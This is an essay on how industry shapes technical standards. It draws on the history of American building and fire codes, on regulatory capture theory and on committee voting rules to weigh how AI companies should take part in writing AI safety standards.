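# Industry influence on AI safety standards: evidence from building and fire codes

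## How private standards become binding rules, and what capture means

A technical standard is a written specification of how something must be built, tested or managed. Most standards come from standards bodies, which are usually private organisations that run committees and votes. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. AI standards cover matters such as how developers test systems, keep records and manage risks. AI companies hold much of the knowledge that goes into these standards, so their employees sit on many of the committees. How much say should firms have over rules that will bind them or their rivals?

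Americans who write building and fire codes have argued about industry influence for more than a century. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the National Electrical Code and many fire codes, grew out of a March 1895 meeting in Boston. *Double Vision*, in Places Journal, reports that five of the six men who attended represented insurance companies and the sixth ran a firm that made fire sprinklers. The sprinkler trade association NFSA identifies the manufacturer among the founders as Frederick Grinnell. Sprinklers were selling well, but installers had no common way of fitting them. A former fire-research director writes in Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones* that the result "was fast becoming a plumber's nightmare". The group's work led to NFPA 13, the first standard for installing sprinklers.

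The insurers wanted smaller claims and the manufacturer wanted sales. Big fires became rarer. By the NFPA's count, 19 of the 20 deadliest in American history happened before 1948. It is unclear how much the codes contributed to this decline, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspects that rising living standards contributed more.

### From a proposal to a building inspector

A model code is a complete set of building or fire rules that a private body writes for states and cities to adopt as law. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit founded in 1994 to merge several regional codes into one, writes the most widely adopted American model codes. It issues new editions every three years.

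One proposal for the 2027 edition would require a firestop system, a seal that slows the spread of fire, around each pipe that passes through a parking garage floor. Anyone may submit such a change if they draft the wording, give a reason and estimate the cost, which the proponent here put at $35 to $50 per pipe. At the committee hearing, members of the public and of the committee asked what the seals would achieve, since garages tend to have large openings between floors along the ramps and outer walls. The committee still recommended approval. Proposals then go through further rounds of comment, and contested ones go to a final vote in which only public-sector members may take part.

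A rule that passes the vote goes into the next edition of the code, but it binds nobody until a state or city adopts it. Some states adopt the ICC's codes unchanged, others amend them, and some let local governments make their own changes. Adoption can be slow. The Cato Institute found large jurisdictions still using the 2015 building code when work on the 2027 edition was already under way. Once adopted, a rule that a volunteer drafted for a private organisation has the force of law. A builder who wants a permit must then show the firestops on the drawings, and a local inspector checks for them on site and can withhold approval until the builder installs them.

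States can also drop a rule from the model code. Most American communities require two staircases in apartment buildings of more than three storeys, while most other countries, including some with far lower death rates from fire, allow taller buildings with one. After a small group of architects and activists drew attention to the difference, several states set up committees to study single-staircase buildings of up to six storeys, and some have legalised them. This seems to be the exception, because writing their own code would be expensive and elected officials mostly accept the model. The Cato Institute complains that this leaves nobody accountable, since legislators say the ICC is responsible and the ICC says the government employees who cast the final vote are. A firm with money at stake has good reason to try to influence the model code, because one sentence in it can become law in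 dozens of states.

### The parallel route under the EU AI Act

Europe uses another mechanism to turn private standards into something close to law. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Providers must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not spell out what counts as enough, so the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards, which their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts.

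If the Commission accepts a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the legal duties it covers. A company may show compliance in another way, but it then needs lawyers and engineers to build its own case, which the regulator can compare with the standard. Most firms will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard, so whoever decides what testing the standard treats as adequate largely decides what the law requires.

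An American state can strike a single rule from the model code before adopting it. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with restrictions, but it does not rewrite the text.

People who work on AI governance began to study other industries' standards seriously a few years ago. In autumn 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, held a series of workshops. Participants used case studies of how several industries had developed their standards to draw lessons for AI. They recommended, among other things, that professional organisations set up funds to widen access to AI standards. In May 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for more such studies. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*,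 Karnofsky (2023) asked, among other things, how far companies, activists and people with a reputation for neutrality had each taken part in writing the rules. The follow-up post, *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards*, reports that the call produced several dozen case studies.

### What capture means

Critics who say that an industry has too much influence over its own rules often call this capture. Capture means steering a rule, or the body that makes it, away from the public interest and towards the interest of a group with a stake in it. The most famous statement of the idea, though not the first, is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash, control over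 the entry of rivals, control over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Firms that can get a rule usually prefer it to cash, because a rule can keep out newcomers who would claim a share of any subsidy.

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, roads were better, and the average rail haul was longer. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short hauls, so Stigler attributed the last pattern to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, argue that thinly populated states would have both long rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Legislators who cared only about safety might therefore have set similar limits.

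The truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain as a way to protect the roads. A truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the train between them, could carry only 7,000.

Inferring capture from who benefits is exactly what later scholars objected to. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

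1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations reach the third item. The ICC's conference, for example, has had the American Gas Association and the American Concrete Institute among its sponsors. Sponsorship gives grounds for suspicion, but it does not identify a rule that changed or a person who changed it. A case from early radio shows that suspicion can mislead. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians commonly attribute this to established stations that wanted no new competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a search of the record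 found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. Influence also takes forms that leave little trace. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveyed models in which firms exert influence through the information they supply, coercive pressure, the prospect of jobs for regulators and sway over committees. Evidence on how often any of this happens was scarce in 2006, and Moss and Carpenter thought that was still broadly true eight years later.

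Their other contribution is to treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a rule does less good than it should, but the public is still better off than with no rule at all. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or to replace it and the agency behind it. They put this in simple algebra. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, and C the loss that capture adds. Without capture, the rule is worth having if B − K is at least η, the smallest net benefit that would justify a rule. Capture is strong when

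B − K − C < η.

Suppose a fire rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60, and that any net gain is enough (η = 0). If an industry's meddling wastes 25, the public still gains 15 and the capture is weak. If it wastes 50, the public loses 10 and the capture is strong. Because the distinction depends on harm rather than motive, a rule that officials wrote purely to please an industry can be only weakly captured, so long as it also protects people.

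Some scholars would rather drop the term "capture". Engstrom (2013) points out that almost any policy can be presented as serving the public interest, so a charge of capture has no firm meaning. Reiss (2014) thinks that using the label condemns close contact between industry and regulators in advance and so obscures what the public gains from it, notably the industry's information. Both objections have merit, and the three-part test partly answers them because anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest was and what the industry did to it.

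This literature is about legislatures and government agencies. Agency officials are supposed to have no stake in the outcome, but a standards committee deliberately seats people who do, often under a balance rule that caps each interest's share of the votes, and expects them to argue for their interests. A company's presence on the committee is therefore not evidence of capture. Showing capture requires showing that the company's efforts made the text worse for the public than it would otherwise have been.

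### Three commercial interests

Firms want different things from a standard. A seller, meaning a firm whose product or service a proposed rule would require or favour, would like a mandate. This is Stigler's third category, the control of substitutes and complements. His examples include butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine and building trade unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. Companies that make firestops would sell more of them under the garage rule, regardless of who proposed it.

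Regulated firms bear the cost of complying with a rule, so they tend to want a weaker one. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a rule weakened or weakly enforced, against the public interest. They believe this is now considerably more common than the kind of capture Stigler described.

Incumbents, or established firms, gain when a rule keeps out or burdens their rivals. Some rules exclude rivals explicitly. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since the board was created in 1938. More often, a rule imposes a cost that a large company can afford and a small one cannot. After large textile firms had met a federal limit on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the expense as an obstacle to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia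 or public support for the limit would explain the firms' silence just as well. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the AI rules that lawmakers intend to restrain them.

A large AI developer can have all three interests in a testing standard at once. It has to comply with the standard, it may be able to afford compliance more easily than a start-up can, and it may also sell testing tools. This makes the motives for its lobbying hard to judge. If it asks for a weaker rule, it may want to save money. If it asks for a stricter one, it may be worried about the technology or hoping that competitors will struggle to keep up, and its public statement would probably look the same in either case.

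### Who gains, and who is safer

People call a proposal self-serving when the firm behind it stands to profit. Who gains from a rule and whether it makes people safer are separate questions. Carrigan and Coglianese observe that Stigler assumed, without showing, that the industry's interest and the public's were opposed. A rule could serve both interests, either one alone, or neither.

| | People are safer | People are no safer |
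|---|---|---|
| The rule's backers profit | Uniform sprinkler installation, which suited insurers and a sprinkler maker | Truck limits in Texas and Louisiana that depended on the number of railway stations served |
| The rule's backers do not profit | Clean-air rules that industry opposed | The second staircase in mid-rise apartment blocks, if its critics are right |

Rules in the top left are common. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large drug companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but drove many small ones out of business.

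A rule in that cell can still be captured. If a standard requires one company's device when a cheaper method would protect people equally well, the public is safer than before but pays too much. This is weak capture, and only a comparison with the cheaper method would reveal it.

Classifying a rule also takes care because its costs can affect safety. If a requirement makes new housing more expensive, builders build less of it and more people stay in older buildings, which the Cato Institute notes are generally less safe. A sprinkler or staircase requirement can therefore protect the residents of a new apartment block while leaving other people less safe than they would have been without it.

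The same two questions apply when a firm wants a rule removed. A builder can save money by getting a rule removed whether it was useless or required a working fire barrier, so the saving alone doesn't show whether the removal endangers anyone.

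## The case for committees on which firms vote

A committee needs someone who knows how a fire barrier behaves in a fire to judge whether a rule requiring it is useful. That person often works for a company that makes, installs or pays for the barrier. Supporters of balanced committees, which limit firms' share of the votes, conclude that these companies should have a vote on the rule.

Supporters of these committees argue that manufacturers bring knowledge from returned parts, failed tests and faulty installations, much of which is never published. Firms could supply the same facts as witnesses without a vote, but supporters also argue that firms are more likely to follow a rule in earnest if they helped write it. And if a firm can help defeat a draft, the other members have to answer it properly when it objects that the draft won't work.

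Supporters also expect the members to check one another. Under the proposed firestop rule for parking garages, the seal maker would profit, the garage owner would pay, and the local inspector would have to enforce the rule. Each has a reason to look for mistakes in the others' claims.

An official who decides alone needs information from the same companies, and may get it in private. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) cites a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups. On a committee, a company at least has to make its claims in front of competitors who can contradict them.

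### What the American rules require

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private body that accredits other organisations, including the NFPA, to write American standards. Its current rules (ANSI, 2025) give any party with a "direct and material interest" in a standard the right to state a position, have it considered and appeal. A standards body may not reserve votes for its own members or impose undue financial barriers to participation. It must disclose, on request, whom each committee member represents.

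When someone objects to a draft, the body must try to resolve the objection and reply in writing with its reasons. If that fails, the objection goes to the voting members, who may change their votes, and the body must tell the objector about the right to appeal. Appeals are about procedure, so a company that loses an engineering argument has no right under these rules to have it heard again, but it can complain that the committee never properly considered the point.

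The cap on seats is less strict than the rest of these rules. ANSI says a committee "should" have a balance of interests. Historically this has meant that no interest category holds more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee, or a majority on any other committee. A body that falls short must look for more members from the missing groups. The ban on dominance by one interest is mandatory, but nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, sometimes dramatically.

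These rules are in use. ANSI (2026) gave accredited bodies until 9 March to confirm that they complied with the 2025 edition, and warned that failing to reply could put their accreditation at risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that also works on AI testing, accepts that the rules govern the American National Standards its computing laboratory develops (*Procedures for the Development of American National Standards*, 2025).

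### How the NFPA's committees work

No interest category may make up more than a third of an NFPA committee. Rob Mathis, a fire marshal at Boeing who sits on the aircraft rescue committee, describes this limit in Fire Apparatus Magazine's *The Workings and Processes of the NFPA 414 Technical Committee*. The categories include manufacturers, users, installers, enforcers, insurers, labour, testing laboratories, consumers and "special experts". A 13-member Standards Council appoints committee members and hears final appeals, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *The NFPA Standards Council*.

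The latest revision of the NFPA's Fire Code shows how long the process takes. According to slides from the NFPA (2024), the public could submit proposals until April 2024, and technical committees met that June to work on a first draft. The public then had until April 2025 to comment, and the committees prepared a second draft. At a meeting, a simple majority is enough to move a text forward. The committee member Clary explains in *How NFPA Committees Get Technical About It* that the formal decision comes later, in a written ballot that requires a two-thirds majority.

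Anyone still opposed had until March 2026 to give notice that they would propose an amendment at the NFPA's annual members' meeting in June. (If nobody successfully challenges a standard, it skips this meeting and NFPA staff send it straight to the Standards Council.) The council was scheduled to issue the new code in August 2026, 28 months after proposals closed.

The members' meeting lets a larger electorate overrule a committee, within limits. In June 2026, members voted on 22 motions across all NFPA standards and passed eight (NFPA, 2026). One change to the fuel gas code passed by 117 votes to 116. That motion and three others then had to go to a further ballot, where an amendment can still fail (NFPA, 2024). For such motions, the extra ballot limits what an industry can gain by filling the hall with its supporters, as steel conduit interests did in 1980.

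### Seats and votes on a committee of twelve

Under a one-third cap, no single interest can pass or block a rule alone if approval requires two-thirds of the votes. On a committee with 12 voting members, for example, one interest can hold at most 4 seats. Approval takes 8 votes and blocking takes 5, so those four members need at least four votes from other interests to pass a rule and at least one to block it.

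If approval needs a share *t* of the votes, an interest can block it alone only if its own share is greater than 1 − *t*. With a cap of one-third and a threshold of two-thirds, the largest permitted share equals 1 − *t*, so no single interest can block approval, though raising either the cap or the threshold could let one do so.

On a 12-seat committee, one abstention can be enough to let four members from the same interest block a proposal. ANSI lets each body choose its own voting rule and offers two-thirds, not counting abstentions, as an example. If a member from another interest abstains, two-thirds of the remaining 11 votes is 7.33, so approval still takes 8 votes, but only seven members remain outside the group of four. A higher threshold has the same effect even when everyone votes. The NFPA reported in 2013 that emergency amendments needed three-quarters of a committee, which would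 let four members block an amendment on a 12-seat committee.

| Votes cast | Share needed | Votes to approve | Votes to block | Can 4 members block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two-thirds | 8 | 5 | No |
| 11 | Two-thirds | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 9 | Two-thirds | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 12 | Three-quarters | 9 | 4 | Yes |

Low turnout could even let one interest approve a rule alone. ANSI's example requires only a majority of the committee to return ballots, and abstentions count towards that majority. If five of the twelve members return nothing and a sixth abstains, the four members from one interest can outvote the other two with exactly two-thirds of the remaining votes. This would be unusual, but the example permits it.

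A more likely failure is that members in different categories want the same thing, because the cap applies to each category separately. IAPMO's *Classification of Committee Members*, which sets out the categories for a plumbing code body, lists manufacturers and installers separately, and ICC's *Standards Development Interest Categories* separates manufacturers from builders, who include installers. This usually makes sense, because a manufacturer wants a high price and an installer wants a product that is cheap and easy to fit. But if a proposed rule would require the product in every new building, the manufacturer would sell more of it and the installer would get more work.

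On the 12-seat committee, four manufacturers and one installer can block any rule that threatens this business. Four manufacturers and four installers together have eight votes, enough to approve a rule that everyone else opposes. The committee still meets the one-third cap, even though two-thirds of its members stand to gain.

ANSI forbids standards bodies to invent categories in order to avoid the balance requirement. In this case the ordinary categories create the imbalance, because manufacturers and installers are counted as separate interests but vote together on a mandate. Checking the committee's overall membership wouldn't reveal the problem, because the alliance depends on the proposal, and the two groups may oppose each other on the next item.

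The committee that coordinates the NFPA's Fire Code had 24 members in February 2024. Six were manufacturers, six were special experts, five were enforcers and three were users. Insurers, installers, labour and testing laboratories had one each. Every category was well below a third of the committee. Yet two voting members came from separate sprinkler trade associations, the American Fire Sprinkler Association and the National Fire Sprinkler Association, and both would presumably welcome a rule requiring more sprinklers. The percentages in each category are therefore a poor guide to who would vote together. This doesn't show that anyone abused the process, and this committee's job is to keep the technical committees' work consistent.

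Consultants are harder still to place. EC&M, a magazine for electrical engineers, reports that the NFPA judges nominees by their employer, meaning their source of funding, and may classify consulting engineers as users. An engineer whose main clients are manufacturers could therefore count towards the users' share. Under NFPA rules, a member whom another interest has retained to represent it on an issue must say so and may not vote on that issue at any stage. This rule covers explicit engagements, but probably not a consultant who hopes to be hired again.

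### The argument applied to AI

Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, make the fullest case for applying this model to AI. They want companies, academics and civil society groups to write voluntary standards together, and government to enforce commitments and police anticompetitive behaviour. They accept that companies may capture such a process, but argue that regulators have similar weaknesses and know less.

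Supporters of these committees argue that firms have knowledge that agencies would struggle to hire. Salaries for new AI PhDs have reached $800,000, which few agencies could pay. Hiring a handful of generalists wouldn't be enough anyway, because testing a medical diagnosis system takes different skills from testing a self-driving car. Supporters also think that people who build a technology are less likely to be surprised by it. The first draft of the EU AI Act assumed that each AI system would serve a particular use, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

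Mueller and Yoo also argue that the AI industry is too divided to act as a bloc. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build applications on other firms' models have different priorities. An application company, for instance, may want a standard that makes developers disclose more about their models' known flaws, while the developers would rather keep the details private.

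This rivalry checks some interests better than others. If one company tries to write its own product into a standard, its competitors have a strong reason to object. Smaller developers, if they are on the committee, have a similar reason to object when a large developer proposes a test that only large developers can afford. But all of them may prefer a standard that requires little of anyone, and then their rivalry does not protect the public. Mueller and Yoo concede that even a divided industry can overwhelm the other participants.

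Much of Mueller and Yoo's evidence comes from the history of internet protocols. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) planned a network architecture in advance, with support from many governments. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, asked for working implementations before it approved a protocol, and its simpler protocols beat ISO's in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Mueller and Yoo conclude that committees should wait to see what works.

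It is doubtful how far this applies to AI safety. Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that internet companies needed common protocols because their products would not connect without them. Most AI standards are meant to protect other people from harm, and a company can sell its model without adopting any. Mueller and Yoo partly anticipate this objection. They accept that a standard against biased outputs may bring a company no immediate return, and they expect lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation to give it a reason to comply. If so, the success of voluntary standards depends a good deal on whether companies believe the government would act.

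Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, offer more direct evidence. Their 2025 study focused on standards for fairness in large language models. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including those who write standards, use them or work in competing organisations. Interviewees generally thought well of the established international bodies' procedures, and one called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. ISO's joint AI committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission had 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

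Interviewees also gave reasons to doubt that equal rules produce equal influence. One said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Others described companies placing experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote in ISO, so a multinational company with people in ten delegations can influence ten votes while each delegation appears to be a national one. A cap on one committee's seats would not prevent this.

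Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, which is a bigger problem for the argument from knowledge. These companies had no tradition of standards work and little incentive to learn it, and preferred faster-moving groups. Industry can therefore have a great deal of influence on a committee that lacks the people who know most about the newest systems.

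The interviews record what insiders believed, and Roberts and Ziosi chose the interviewees for variety, so the interviews do not measure how common any of this is. They also do not trace a particular clause to a company's pressure, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require. Still, insiders are well placed to know who does the work.

### Paid members, absent consumers and delay

Employers pay most committee members, so it is natural to doubt that these members vote on the merits. The organizations that set committee rules are open about employers' influence. ANSI classifies members by the interests of their employers or sponsors. In a slide from its briefing on antitrust law, the NFPA tells participants to "follow guidance and direction from your employer". Under its committee policy, *CP#7-04*, the ICC has applicants state whether they would have an "instructed vote" and who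 would fund them. Supporters reply that an open advocate is easier to discount than a supposedly neutral expert with undisclosed clients. I find this persuasive only when someone equally well prepared argues the other side.

Consumers have the weakest representation. The NFPA's Fire Code coordinating committee had a consumer category but no members in it. Training slides from ANSI (2025) describe a fund, begun in May 2022, that helps consumers take part, but ANSI does not require standards bodies to fund their participation. Funding solves only part of the problem. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Others said wider participation had slowed the work, because new people joined late and reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

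On building-code committees, fire marshals and insurers can partly make up for the absence of consumers, since they also want fewer fires. AI committees would need equivalent members, but people who have inspected many AI systems or paid many claims for AI accidents are probably still scarce.

A two-thirds rule also favours the status quo. Building codes usually contain many requirements already, so a deadlock leaves most protections in place. In AI there is often no earlier standard to fall back on, so a company that wants no rule needs only enough allies to block one.

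Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each stakeholder group. They imagine a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them oppose a draft. Under the usual definition of consensus, the other 85% could still approve it after a genuine attempt to meet the objections. Requiring consensus in each group would prevent that, but it would also give companies a veto, however few seats they held, and make deadlock more likely.

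Even without deadlock, ISO standards take 18 to 36 months. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these bring less scrutiny and a greater risk of capture. They propose that formal bodies standardise settled matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave new testing methods to industry consortia and government AI institutes. This makes sense for speed, but it would send some of the newest questions, on which companies' advantage in knowledge is greatest, to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the leading AI developers.

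## The case for leaving the final vote to public officials

Companies may propose changes to the ICC's codes, argue for them at hearings and apply for committee seats, but government employees cast the final vote. The ICC calls this the governmental consensus process.

In *Everyone has a voice in building code changes*, published in the ICC's magazine, Friesen (2022) argues for leaving the final vote to public officials. A manufacturer gains if the code recognises its product, and a contractor may gain if the code allows a particular way of installing it, but an official, Friesen writes, has "absolutely zero financial interest in the outcome". Officials also enforce the code every day, so they know what it takes to put a change into practice. Friesen is an engineer who once worked for a maker of heating and cooling equipment, so the argument has some support outside government.

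The ICC's supporters think a code body can use companies' knowledge without giving them the final vote. For example, a company that makes fire seals can explain how fire spreads through a gap in a floor without deciding whether every builder must buy the seals.

### From proposal to final result

The ICC's *2024 Group A Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2024) contains the rules for the 2027 edition. The ICC divides the codes into two groups. In each three-year cycle, its committees hear proposals for one group in the first year and for the other in the second, and officials vote on both in the third.

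| Stage | Dates for the 2027 edition | Who votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee hearing | Spring 2024 or spring 2025 | Committee members | Simple |
| Second committee hearing | October 2024 or October 2025 | The same committee | Simple |
| Public comment hearing | 19–23 April 2026 | Officials and honorary members who attend | Simple or two-thirds |
| Online vote | 8–22 May 2026 | All validated officials and honorary members | Simple or two-thirds |

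People who submit a proposal must name any client they represent. At the committee hearings, each speaker gets two minutes to argue for or against a proposal and one minute for rebuttal, according to Building Safety Journal's *Ask Me Anything* (2025). The committee then debates, votes and gives a reason for its decision. Anyone who disagrees can submit a comment, which brings the proposal back to the same committee for its second hearing.

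If nobody files a further comment on a proposal, officials accept it as the committees left it, in a single vote on a long list of proposals, without debate. Only disputed proposals get a separate discussion and go on to the online ballot. The ICC's *2026 Final Public Comment Hearing Results* (2026) list a few hundred disputed proposals, while the whole cycle had more than 2,300, so the committees in effect decide most of them.

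Anyone may speak at the public comment hearing, but only officials and honorary members can vote. Honorary members, whom the ICC has recognised for outstanding service, need not hold public office. They make up about 4% of the eligible voters. The ICC adds the online votes to those from the hearing. Officials who voted at the hearing can change their vote online, and only the later vote then counts.

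A validation committee then checks the results, and the ICC's board confirms them. Building Safety Journal's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026) reports that the validation committee found no irregularities in the latest vote. Anyone could appeal within 30 days, but only on the grounds that the ICC had not followed its procedure.

In the 2019 cycle, the ICC counted 1,341 proposed changes, 2,261 voters and 367,345 votes, or about 274 votes per change and 162 per voter. Disputed changes probably averaged more votes, since undisputed ones do not go on the online ballot.

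### How a committee can raise the bar to two-thirds

Officials vote last, but the committee's decision determines what share of their votes a proposal needs. If the committee approved the proposal at its second hearing, a simple majority of officials can approve the same text. Officials need a two-thirds majority to approve a proposal that the committee disapproved or a version that it did not back.

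Suppose 274 officials vote on a proposal, the average for 2019:

| Committee's decision at its second hearing | What supporters want from officials | Votes to approve | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | The committee's version | 138 | 137 |
| Approved | A different version | 183 | 92 |
| Disapproved | Any version | 183 | 92 |

Opponents need 137 votes to block the proposal, but only 92 if the committee sides with them. If one member's vote decides the committee's position, that vote changes the number of officials' votes opponents need by 45.

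Committee seats are therefore valuable to companies. The rules reserve at least a third of each committee for regulators. The other members are what the ICC calls producers (such as builders, contractors and manufacturers) and users (such as building owners, designers and insurers). A committee decides by simple majority, so producers and users can defeat a proposal even if every regulator supports it. Producers and users often want different things, and the board that appoints them is almost entirely government representatives. Still, the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the main trade association of American house builders, had members on most of the committees for the 2027 codes, according to its *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026).

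The conflict-of-interest rule for committees is also weaker than the ICC's public description suggests. *The Code Development Process* states that committee members cannot vote where they have a conflict of interest, but the detailed rules require members to withdraw only if they have an *undisclosed* interest or submitted the proposal themselves. A window manufacturer who discloses the interest can apparently vote on a window requirement that someone else proposed.

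A rule change for the 2027 edition gave committees more power. If a committee disapproves a proposal at both of its hearings and the public comment hearing also ends in disapproval, the proposal never reaches the online ballot, so officials who didn't attend that hearing can't vote on it. Approval at the public comment hearing takes a two-thirds vote if the committee disapproved the proposal, so a proposal can fail even if 60% of the officials in the room support it. Of 35 structural items on the list for the 2026 hearing, 12 ended in disapproval, and the new rule kept 11 of those off the ballot.

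NAHB supported this change because online voters had approved several proposals for the 2021 energy code that had been rejected at the hearings. The new rule stopped proposals including stricter wildfire requirements, which NAHB opposed. A reasonable argument for the rule is that officials who sat through the debate may know more about a proposal than those who vote from home. But the rule takes power away from the large electorate of officials that is supposed to make the process trustworthy.

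### How many votes each government gets

The ICC's *Bylaws for the International Code Council, Inc* (2026) allocate voting representatives by population:

| Population | Voting representatives |
|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 4 |
| 50,001 to 150,000 | 8 |
| Over 150,000 | 12 |

Each representative casts one vote, and nobody may vote by proxy. This formula gives small places more votes per resident than large ones. A town of 5,000 people has one vote for every 1,250 residents, while a city of three million has one for every 250,000.

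Each member is a government unit, department or agency, so one jurisdiction can have more than one membership. EECC (2016), a coalition that campaigns for energy-efficient codes, told its supporters that a county's fire safety office and its building inspection office can each join and vote.

Small towns are the obvious place to start for anyone who wants to gather votes. Each small town has four votes, and three of them together have as many representatives as one department of a large city. NAHB put the annual dues for a jurisdiction of under 50,000 people at $145, which even a very small town could afford.

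### Whether officials have a stake

Before voting online, officials must confirm that they work on laws or rules about public health, safety or welfare. They must also promise not to vote on a change that would directly benefit them or a company with which they have a business relationship. The ICC introduced this declaration in the 2026 vote. It is stricter than the rule for committee members, who can disclose an interest and vote anyway.

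However, the definition of an official is broad enough to include people who do this work part time. In the leaflet that gives the dues, NAHB tells members that many "home building professionals" can become their jurisdiction's voting representative because they sit on eligible boards and commissions. A builder on a local board could then help decide what the code makes builders pay for. The declaration might not prevent this, because a rule that saves every builder a little money may not count as a "direct" benefit to one of them.

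It is unclear how many voters have such ties. The ICC keeps a record of individual votes for audits but does not publish it. This secrecy protects inspectors from local builders who want to know how they voted, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether voters with industry ties vote differently. Even officials without such ties may have their own reasons to favour more rules.

### Whether officials know the subject and turn up

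Officials understand much of what they vote on. Friesen lists building and plumbing inspectors, engineers and public health officials among them. An inspector who has looked for missing fire seals on building sites knows things a manufacturer may not, such as whether a seal is still visible once the ceiling is up.

The proposals range from plumbing to structural engineering, and few people can judge all of them. In 2019, the average voter voted on about an eighth of the proposed changes. The vote totals don't show whether officials kept to the subjects they knew, which would be a good sign, or voted only on the items a lobby group had pointed out to them.

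The ballot gives voters access to the committees' reasons and to recordings of the hearings. Voters must declare either that they have done enough work to be "an informed voter" or that the government they represent is directing their vote. A representative who votes on a mayor's instructions therefore does not have to know anything about the subject of the vote.

Turnout is a weaker point, since only about 15% of the ICC's 15,362 voting representatives voted in the 2019 cycle. Even so, online voting removed a large obstacle. Officials previously had to attend the final hearing, so a small town that wanted to use all four votes had to pay for four people's travel and hotels and do without them at work for several days. That favoured any cause whose supporters could get to the hearing, which mattered in the 2008 vote on sprinklers in new homes.

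More officials have recently qualified to vote. The ICC's *Code Development Process by the Numbers* (2024) lists 1,573 validated government representatives at the end of March 2024, early in the cycle. The 2026 edition lists 4,239 by April 2026, shortly before the final vote. All of them could vote, but many may not have. They were also unevenly spread across states: Colorado had 255, Florida had 126 with about four times the population, and Indiana had five.

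### Who recruits and informs the voters

When turnout is so low that a few hundred votes can settle a question, a group can change the result by registering a few dozen friendly officials. Both sides of the energy debate have tried to register their supporters to vote. EECC's fact sheet explained how officials could find out how many votes their jurisdiction had and register to use them. NAHB's *Code Development* encourages members to build relationships with local building officials and "ensure those officials are eligible to vote".

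Helping an official register isn't cheating, and if both sides do it, the electorate may become larger and more representative. The ICC reviewed its voter rolls after the disputed energy vote in 2019. According to the findings quoted in New Buildings Institute's *2021 Energy Code Progress Challenged*, 124 governments had applied to join for that part of the cycle. Two of them had missed the deadline, but their votes had not affected any outcome. The review tested whether the new voters were eligible, so it could not show whether one side had recruited most of them.

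Governments now have to apply much earlier. To vote in May 2026, a new member had to apply by 8 March 2024, before the first committee hearing and more than two years before the ballot. A lobby group therefore can't wait to see which proposals are likely to fail and then sign up new towns. Towns that were already members could name new representatives until 30 days before the public comment hearing, so a lobby group can still encourage them to fill their unused places.

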